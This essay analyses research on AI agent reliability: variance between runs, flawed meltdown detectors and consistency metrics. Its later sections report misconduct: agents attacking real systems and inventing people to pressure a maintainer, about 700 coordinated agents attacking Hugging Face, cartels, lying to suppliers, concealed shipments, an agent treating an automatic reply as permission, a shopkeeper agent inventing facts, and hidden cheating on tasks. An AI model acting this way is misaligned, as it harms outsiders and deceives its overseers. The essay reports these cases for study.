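The lack of a deadline also makes it unclear which runs count as failures. If Zhang had set a 500-hour limit in advance, Gemini's first run would have been a failure and its second a success. Because there was no limit, both were successes. A run that is still stuck after a month, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, has no final result, and the researcher knows only that finishing would take longer than a month. To estimate a collapse rate from games like this, testers would have to fix the scaffold and the time limit in advance and repeat the run several times.

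### Separating luck from inconsistency

*BALROG* (2024), a collection of game tests for language models, repeats its runs. One of its games is NetHack, in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and starts again from the beginning after dying. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, completed 1.57% of the game on average, with a standard error of 0.40 percentage points over five seeds. The standard deviation was therefore about 0.89 points, more than half the average.

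For some models, readers can work out from the published figures how many runs made progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with images, averaged 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48 points. If one of five runs scores x and the others score zero, the mean and standard error are both x/5. Because scores cannot be negative, the two are equal only in this case, so one run must have reached about 2.4% while the other four made no measurable progress. That run was the best by any model in the test, although Gemini's average was less than a third of o1-preview's.

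These models are long outdated, and their scores are so close to zero that they provide little evidence about rare collapses in capable agents. The scores also don't show whether Gemini once got an easy dungeon or happened to play well.

To tell these apart, a tester needs several seeds and several runs on each. The following two invented agents each run a start-up twice in three different markets:

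| Market | Final funds of agent A | Final funds of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 and $1,100,000 | $400,000 and $1,600,000 |
| 2 | $400,000 and $600,000 | $600,000 and $1,400,000 |
| 3 | $1,400,000 and $1,600,000 | $900,000 and $1,100,000 |

Both agents have the same six results, so their average and overall spread are the same. But agent A's two results in each market are close together. The standard deviation within a market is about $141,000, while the standard deviation between markets, after subtracting the part due to variation between runs, is about $490,000. For agent B, every market has the same average of $1 million, and the standard deviation within a market is about $594,000. The main risk for A's owner is therefore which market the company enters, while B's owner could get a very different result by starting again in the same market.

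In the formula by Milletarì and Kundu, τ² is the variation between markets and s² is the variation between runs in one market. With one run per seed, YC-Bench can measure only their sum. CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench estimate s², but only for one market each. If a model has a habit that happens to hurt its results in that market, more runs there will not show that it does well elsewhere.

Runs that use the same seed can still differ in luck. Many games draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so if an agent takes one extra step, every later random outcome can change. Two runs in the same dungeon may soon face different monsters. CEO-Bench reduces this problem by keeping separate sequences for different parts of the simulated business.

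Some models are cheap enough to test with several runs in each of several markets. A YC-Bench run cost about $86 in fees with Claude Opus 4.6 and $7.62 with GLM-5. Five runs in each of ten markets would cost about $4,300 for Opus 4.6 and $381 for GLM-5, which earned almost as much in the simulation.

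## Experiments that repeat the same tasks many times

The business simulations had at most six runs per model, too few to measure reliability. Five studies from 2026 used much shorter tasks, which made thousands of runs practical. Most of those runs lasted tens of actions, compared with thousands of messages in Vending-Bench 2, so they provide little evidence about agents that break down late in a long job. But they can show how often the same agent succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, and whether this happens less often with stronger models.

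### How much a score changes between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. They ran each of 12 configurations (combinations of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings) ten times on the full set, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Someone who runs two agents once each can therefore easily mistake a three-point difference due to chance for a real improvement.

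These ranges describe averages over 500 tasks, which hide most of the variation. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks per run in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. But it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five, so the result varied between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks. The total barely changed because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others, which can't happen when someone gives the agent a single task.

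Setting the temperature to 0 did not make any configuration more consistent. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in the other four, though with ten runs each the increases could be noise. DeepSWE-preview also performed worse at temperature 0. In the other scaffold, a minimal one called nano-agent, its success rate fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at both temperatures.

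The scaffold also had a large effect. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved about 64% of the tasks per run with nano-agent but about 35% with R2E-Gym. When it had five attempts per task in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, it solved about 60% of the tasks at least once. The model could evidently repair most of these faults in either scaffold, but it often needed several tries in R2E-Gym.

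Detecting a real two-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per agent.

The stronger agent was also more consistent. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It solved 64% of those tasks every time, compared with 29% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The comparison covers only two agents on one benchmark.

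### Gradual drift or one early mistake?

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied why agents fail at tasks they can solve, using runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail and Kubernetes. Tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 22.5% (515 pairs) had mixed results. Because the model and the task are the same within a pair, neither can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

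Lee compared the tools that the runs used. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. If the list contains tools A, B and C and a run used A, B and D, they share two tools out of four, so the adherence is 0.5.

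In 488 mixed pairs with enough data, adherence was on average 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that this difference goes with a success rate about five points higher. The link is loose, since successful runs had the higher adherence in only about 60% of the pairs.

To find out when runs went wrong, Lee measured the gap at several points:

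| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap between successful and failed runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | +0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | +0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | +0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | +0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that agents drift away from the usual solution gradually, and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. As further evidence, Lee reports almost no correlation between how early a run first used an unlisted tool and whether it succeeded. One unlisted call also raised the chance that the next call was unlisted by 22.7 percentage points, from a base rate of about 18%.

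The table is weaker evidence for gradual drift than it seems. The gaps at 25%, 50% and 75% are nearly the same size, although only the one at 75% is statistically significant. The gap grows mostly in the final quarter, when agents typically write files and submit their work. A run that is already failing may never call the tools for those steps, which would make its low adherence a result of the failure rather than its cause.

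The measure can also miss an early mistake, because the agent has made only a few calls after 10% of a typical run and the adherence score counts only the names of tools, not how the agent used them. In the Django example from Bjarnason and colleagues, both runs began with the same shell tool and differed only in where they searched, so their adherence at that point would have been identical.

Even Lee's own illustrative example looks more like a sudden break. In a task about a GitHub milestone, two runs of the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls. One finished on its sixth call, while the other fetched a web page instead, made 32 more calls to unlisted tools and never wrote the required file.

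An agent that repeatedly uses unlisted tools isn't necessarily confused either, since opening one web page often gives it a good reason to open the next. If the chance that another unlisted call follows is about 41%, a streak lasts 1.7 calls on average. In the two-state model, where an agent is either working or confused, this would be a very fast recovery, unlike the long breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench.

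### Is the variation between runs as good as random?

The causal claim depends on differences between runs of the same pair being effectively random. That is reasonable in the sense that the sampling software draws tokens without information about which choice will succeed. Lee also checked whether the opening move mattered. When the runs of a mixed pair started with different tools, those with the less common opening succeeded 51.3% of the time, about what one would expect if it didn't matter.

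Although the draws are random, adherence is not, because an agent chooses its later tools in response to what has happened so far. For example, a tool might time out in one run, and the agent might try three others and still fail. The timeout would have caused both the low adherence and the failure, so steering the agent back to the usual tools would not have helped. The check of opening moves can't rule out such events later in the run.

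Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to test this. A tester would copy each run at the 75% point, let one copy continue, and steer the other back towards the usual tools. Until someone does this, the study provides much stronger evidence that luck determines many outcomes than that drift is the mechanism.

The estimated benefit of restarting runs is also uncertain. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that restarted runs would match the adherence of successful ones. But a restart is just another attempt, and the average success rate over all runs in the mixed pairs was about 49.4%. At that rate, the gain would be about 4.5 points, roughly half of Lee's estimate of 8.8. A monitor in real use would also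 restart runs on tasks that the agent always fails, where another attempt would not help.

### Do stronger models vary more on long tasks?

Khanal and colleagues varied task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

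Average success with the standard scaffold fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of work. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person an hour may need just four to eight tool calls.

Eight of the ten models in Khanal and colleagues' study completed more of the long tasks than they would be expected to if errors were independent. This mostly contradicts the study's claim that linked errors make success decline faster than independent errors would. The study treats the third group of tasks as four times as long as the first, so with independent errors, a model that completes 75.8% of the first group should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the third. The model in the study's example, Qwen3 30B, completed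 only 22.2%, which does fit the claim.

In any case, linked errors would not explain a faster decline. If an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps and the errors are independent, 37% of runs have no errors. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, the other 99% would have none. Linked errors do more harm than independent ones only if an agent can recover from a single mistake but not from a series.

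Their most surprising claim is that stronger models vary more on long tasks, which they call a "capability signature". To measure this, they divide the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. But they take the variance across tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task. If every result is either a success or a failure, a success rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p), so the ratio can be estimated from the success rates alone:

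| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported ratio | Ratio estimated from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
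| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The estimates use no data from repeated runs, yet they put the same four models far above the rest. An agent that always solved the same 94% of short tasks and the same 83% of long ones would have a ratio of 2.5, even though its results never changed. Weak models have low ratios because they fail almost every long task, which leaves little variance. Agents attempted each task three times, but the results tables list single-attempt success and partial credit, not how often all three attempts succeeded.

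### A meltdown detector that misses loops

Khanal and colleagues also report that the best models have the most meltdowns. Their detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but almost none of the weaker models'. They suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

The detector calculates the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

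H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The value rises with the variety of tools:

| Last five calls | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 |
| Two tools, three and two times | 0.97 |
| Three tools, two, two and one times | 1.52 |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 |
| Five different tools | 2.32 |

A run counts as a meltdown when the entropy rises above 1.711, which requires at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that only repeats a single call has an entropy of 0, so its run is not counted. Khanal and colleagues describe the runs that spiral as calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes, but that behaviour would lower the entropy. Their scaffold also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, so the simplest loops ended early without counting as meltdowns.

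The detector can also flag good work, such as when an agent searches the web, opens a page, reads a file and writes its answer, using four different tools in a row. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 both succeeded in 79.8% of their attempts at the longest tasks, but the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek's runs and 4% of Kimi's. Different habits in mixing tools could alone explain this gap. The researchers set the threshold automatically from short runs and have not yet compared the flags with human judgements, so the 19% is better treated as a rate of varied tool use than as a rate of collapse.

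### Notes on top of a full history

The second scaffold in the same study gave agents a scratchpad and included its contents in every prompt. On the two longer groups of tasks, no model did better with the scratchpad. Partial-credit scores fell by between 0.03 and 0.14 for six models and changed by 0.03 or less for the other four. Khanal and colleagues recommend against adding this kind of memory to long-running agents without careful testing.

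However, this scaffold kept the conversation history, so the notes mostly repeated text already in the agent's context, and they used up steps and tokens in a run limited to 70 steps. The experiment is a good reason not to add notes to a run that fits in the context window, but it did not test whether notes help when the scaffold drops older text, as in Vending-Bench and YC-Bench.

### Consistency over two years of model releases

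Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy has improved much faster than consistency. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in them.

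For each task, they calculate outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes and one failure score 0.36, and three and two score 0.04. A wider consistency score averages this with two others, which measure how similar the agent's actions were and how much its use of time and money varied.

Outcome consistency remained low for all models. The overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with rephrased instructions and broken tools, and how well they judge their own success. The score improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On repeated attempts, agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in different orders. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Newer models, however, were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer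 to their actual success rate, and they broke the airline's rules less often.

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. A model that fails every attempt scores a perfect 1. If it improves until it solves each task half the time, its score falls close to the minimum, and the score rises again only as the model's success rate approaches 100%. Even if every change made models better, the formula would therefore produce some of the slow progress in consistency on a hard benchmark and some of the apparent advantage of small models over large ones.

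The settings also differed between models. The researchers used temperature 0 where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults. This could make newer models look less consistent, though the effect is probably small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found no gain in consistency from temperature 0, and Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than others. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so older quotations of those scores may be wrong.

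### Systematic and random errors

A model can fail a question because it always gives the same wrong answer, or because its answers vary and some are wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

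Coding tasks are scored by which tests the agent's program passes. If it passes one test in 70% of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a pass is 0.30. The average result is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of a pass, so bias² is 0.3², or 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The random share is the variance divided by the total, 0.21/0.30, or 70%. For a single test, this share always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent tried again.

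The share of error due to variance is useful for deciding whether to retry, but it can rise while an agent becomes more consistent. If variance halves from 0.20 to 0.10 while bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the share rises from 33% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, questions about AI safety, and software repair tasks. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Random variation made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the comparison alone can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

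They therefore split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half had a clearly higher random share, although it was about as accurate as the shorter half. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not prove that longer reasoning causes more random errors, because a model that happens to start on an unclear line of thought may also take longer to finish.

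By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to notice and correct mistakes. Answers that run long within a fixed budget evidently differ from answers that are long because a user asked for more reasoning.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with model size because bias fell faster than variance, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

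Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. For o4-mini on a set of science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, but these measurements alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

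### Does capability bring consistency?

The amount of variation between runs depends heavily on how it is measured, even for the same runs. The next table applies four measures to three models in Lee's Toolathlon data, with average success rates of 43.5%, 15.1% and 3.5%. The last two rows are calculated from two published figures for each model: the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time. The retry chance applies the idea of Hägele and colleagues to whole tasks.

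| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on all three attempts | 30.6% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Share of solvable tasks with mixed results | 46.8% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Chance that retrying a failed task succeeds | 16% | 9% | 3% |

Opus 4.5 is the most consistent of the three models by the first two measures but the least consistent by the outcome-consistency formula, because Gemini 2.5 Flash fails nearly every task and so almost always gets the same result. The retry chance is highest for Opus 4.5, so a larger share of its failures is due to luck than for the other two models.

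Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because the variation between runs depends on the success rate. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on a task, two attempts give different results 18% of the time. This rises to 50% of the time when the chance of success is 50%, and falls back to 18% when it is 90%. An improving model therefore becomes less predictable on a hard task before it becomes more predictable. On easy tasks, most models already succeed more than half the time, so further progress makes them more consistent. This fits the larger gains on tau-bench than on GAIA, and the opposite trends on easy and hard questions in the Qwen3 experiments.

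Where the studies allow a direct comparison, stronger agents succeed on every attempt at more tasks. The office-task results of Li and colleagues, who tested the much newer Claude Opus 5, are consistent with this. No study found a model whose results did not vary between runs. Even Opus 4.5, the best model in the Toolathlon data, failed some attempts at nearly half the tasks it could solve.

The ratio that Khanal and colleagues use can't be compared with any of the four measures because it doesn't use repeated runs of a task. If testers published how many attempts succeeded on each task, readers could calculate the four measures themselves, which would clear up much of the remaining confusion. To study collapses, readers would also need the transcripts.

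## Failures in real businesses and on live systems

Agents that deal with real customers or work on the open internet meet people and systems that no test designer planned for. But hardly anyone runs the same real business twice under the same conditions, so most evidence from outside closed simulations is from single cases.

### A small shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that the company opened with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler.

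Claudius kept trading all month but lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

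Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers, it agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly wrote down a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn.

### An agent that claimed to be a person

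Most of the shop's losses came from steady bad judgement, but one episode looked more like the start of a collapse. On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send a series of e-mails to Anthropic's security team.

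Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team said that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

In the two-state model, this was a confused spell of about a day that ended in recovery. Claudius recovered by inventing a false fact, which it left in its notes, whereas the Gemini agent in the first Vending-Bench recovered by noticing the date of an e-mail. A tester who checked only whether the agent was trading again would miss this difference.

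Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended, though the agent did discover some deceptions in the setup, such as messages that went through Slack although its instructions said e-mail. One episode in about a month is too little data to estimate the frequency precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one episode every three years to more than five a month.

### The second phase

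Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius also got new instructions, a web browser, a customer database, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

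Anthropic counts the procedures it imposed among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This made its prices higher and its promised delivery times longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since Claudius had lost money in the first phase on items whose cost it never looked up. But nobody ran the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old ones, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Customer behavior also changed, as employees gradually tired of pressing the agent for discounts.

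The profit chart also combines all locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a loss in London, just as an average over several simulated runs can hide a collapse in one of them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager.

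Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which limits the errors one can catch in the other's work. Suppose 10% of a shopkeeper's offers are bad. If a manager independently misses 10% of those, 1% of all offers are bad and go through. If the manager makes the same mistakes as the shopkeeper, it misses all the bad offers and the figure stays at 10%. The agents could also make each other worse. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". These exchanges stopped only after Anthropic tightened the agents' instructions.

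People had to step in repeatedly. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee warned them. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and declared another employee the head of the business. Without these interventions, some of the mistakes might have ended the business, or the agent might have corrected them itself. It is impossible to tell which from the shop's record, because that record reflects the combined work of the agent and the people who helped it.

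### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

Anthropic lost some money and metal cubes through the shop's failures, but in July 2026 agents in a security test tried to harm people outside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI gave them real internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

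| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

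The agents in these runs caused harm without collapsing. They kept track of their task and kept looking for ways to complete it, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI's own mistakes contributed, because in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

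Mythos 5 crossed the line in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference, but it assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's one affected run used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. That run might have gone differently without the earlier agent. The ten affected runs therefore count as fewer than ten independent observations.

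### Replaying the decision

Anthropic and AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The 83% is the chance of an attack once the agent has reached that point. If one run in ten reached it, an attack from there would occur in about 8% of all runs. Replays make a rare event easier to study because the tester does not have to wait for it to happen again, but they do not show how often agents get into such a situation. They also begin with a history in which earlier steps had already led towards the attack. Since models tend to continue patterns in their context, the replays may overstate how likely an agent with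 a cleaner history would be to attack.

AISI investigated whether the agent had mistaken a real project for part of the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It sometimes justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

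Mythos 5 behaved harmfully and fairly consistently from the point in the transcript where the replays began. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, its errors here were mostly bias. They expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident, which does not fit this case well, at least from that point on.

Another incident from the same summer looks more like an accident. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. OpenAI reports that its model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the simulation. A correct description of the environment might have prevented this, though it made no difference in the Mythos 5 incident.

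### Agents that communicate

The largest incident of the summer came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

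The messages are the evidence that the runs were linked. The number of participants alone would not show that the agents influenced one another, because about 700 of the 1,200 would also have joined if each had independently had a 58% chance of attacking.

Like clustering by task, such links reduce the information in a set of runs. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then m agents give as much information about the average rate as

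m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. METR did not publish a value for ρ, but a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce 1,200 agents to the equivalent of about ten. For the question of how often a whole group of agents turns to an attack, the incident is a single observation.

Parallel runs can become connected without anyone planning it. OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and the agents in AISI's test used a public website. Testers who want to treat parallel runs as independent therefore have to check that no run could read what another had written. Agents can also fail together without communicating. After the first phase of its shop, Anthropic warned that businesses run by similar models might go wrong at the same time for similar reasons.

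### High scores and bad conduct

Misconduct was common and often profitable in the vending simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games with competing machines. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in its four games and never took part, but Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes mistakes of memory. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each can by 26% and improved the agent's score.

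The change from a cartel in six games to none in four is unlikely to be chance (p-value of about 0.005). However, the two models faced different competitors, and a cartel needs a willing partner, although a model can propose one to anybody. The improvement did not extend to honesty with suppliers, so a tester who checked only for price-fixing would have wrongly concluded that Opus 5.5 behaved well.

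Scores do not separate honest agents from dishonest ones either. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests. GPT-6 Sol earned almost as much, but it lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to conceal duplicate shipments. An agent that follows such a policy all year could have very consistent results, and good notes would help it follow the policy.

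Astra had a clean record in the vending simulation but not in a security test. In September 2026, AISI tested whether models would attack software outside the permitted scope, this time entirely in simulation and again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it took fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

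AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

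OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests of realistic browsing and office tasks, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Both results can be true, because filling in a web form and attempting a difficult hacking task give an agent different incentives to misbehave. A model may have improved on the first while getting worse on the second, which a single misconduct rate would hide.

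An agent's ability to work steadily for a long time is also weak evidence that it will stay within its authority. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. AISI had authorised these attacks, so the runs were not harmful, but they show that Astra can pursue a difficult goal for almost two days without breaking down. AISI's September test is less reassuring about whether Astra stays within its authority.

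An agent that succeeds may have done so by breaking the rules. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted to cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it, so a tester who reads only the final answer and the agent's own account can miss the cheating.

### Why these figures give no rate for ordinary use

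These percentages don't measure how likely an agent in an ordinary company is to do something harmful. AISI switched off filters that public versions of the models have, and its July test combined a very hard task with open internet access. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The models may also have acted differently because they suspected a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September results. Ordinary users might see far fewer attacks of this kind, but they also give agents many untested tasks, often with less monitoring than in a government laboratory, so the test rates are not a safe upper limit on all kinds of harm.

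Published incidents are also a biased sample, because people report them for being unusual. A list of breaches doesn't include the number of uneventful runs or any breach that nobody noticed.

After Claude models reached real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic tried a more systematic search. It scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give a useful rate, because all four incidents came from tests by one partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. The rate in those tests must have been much higher than the average, and Claude may never have had a similar opportunity in most of the other transcripts.

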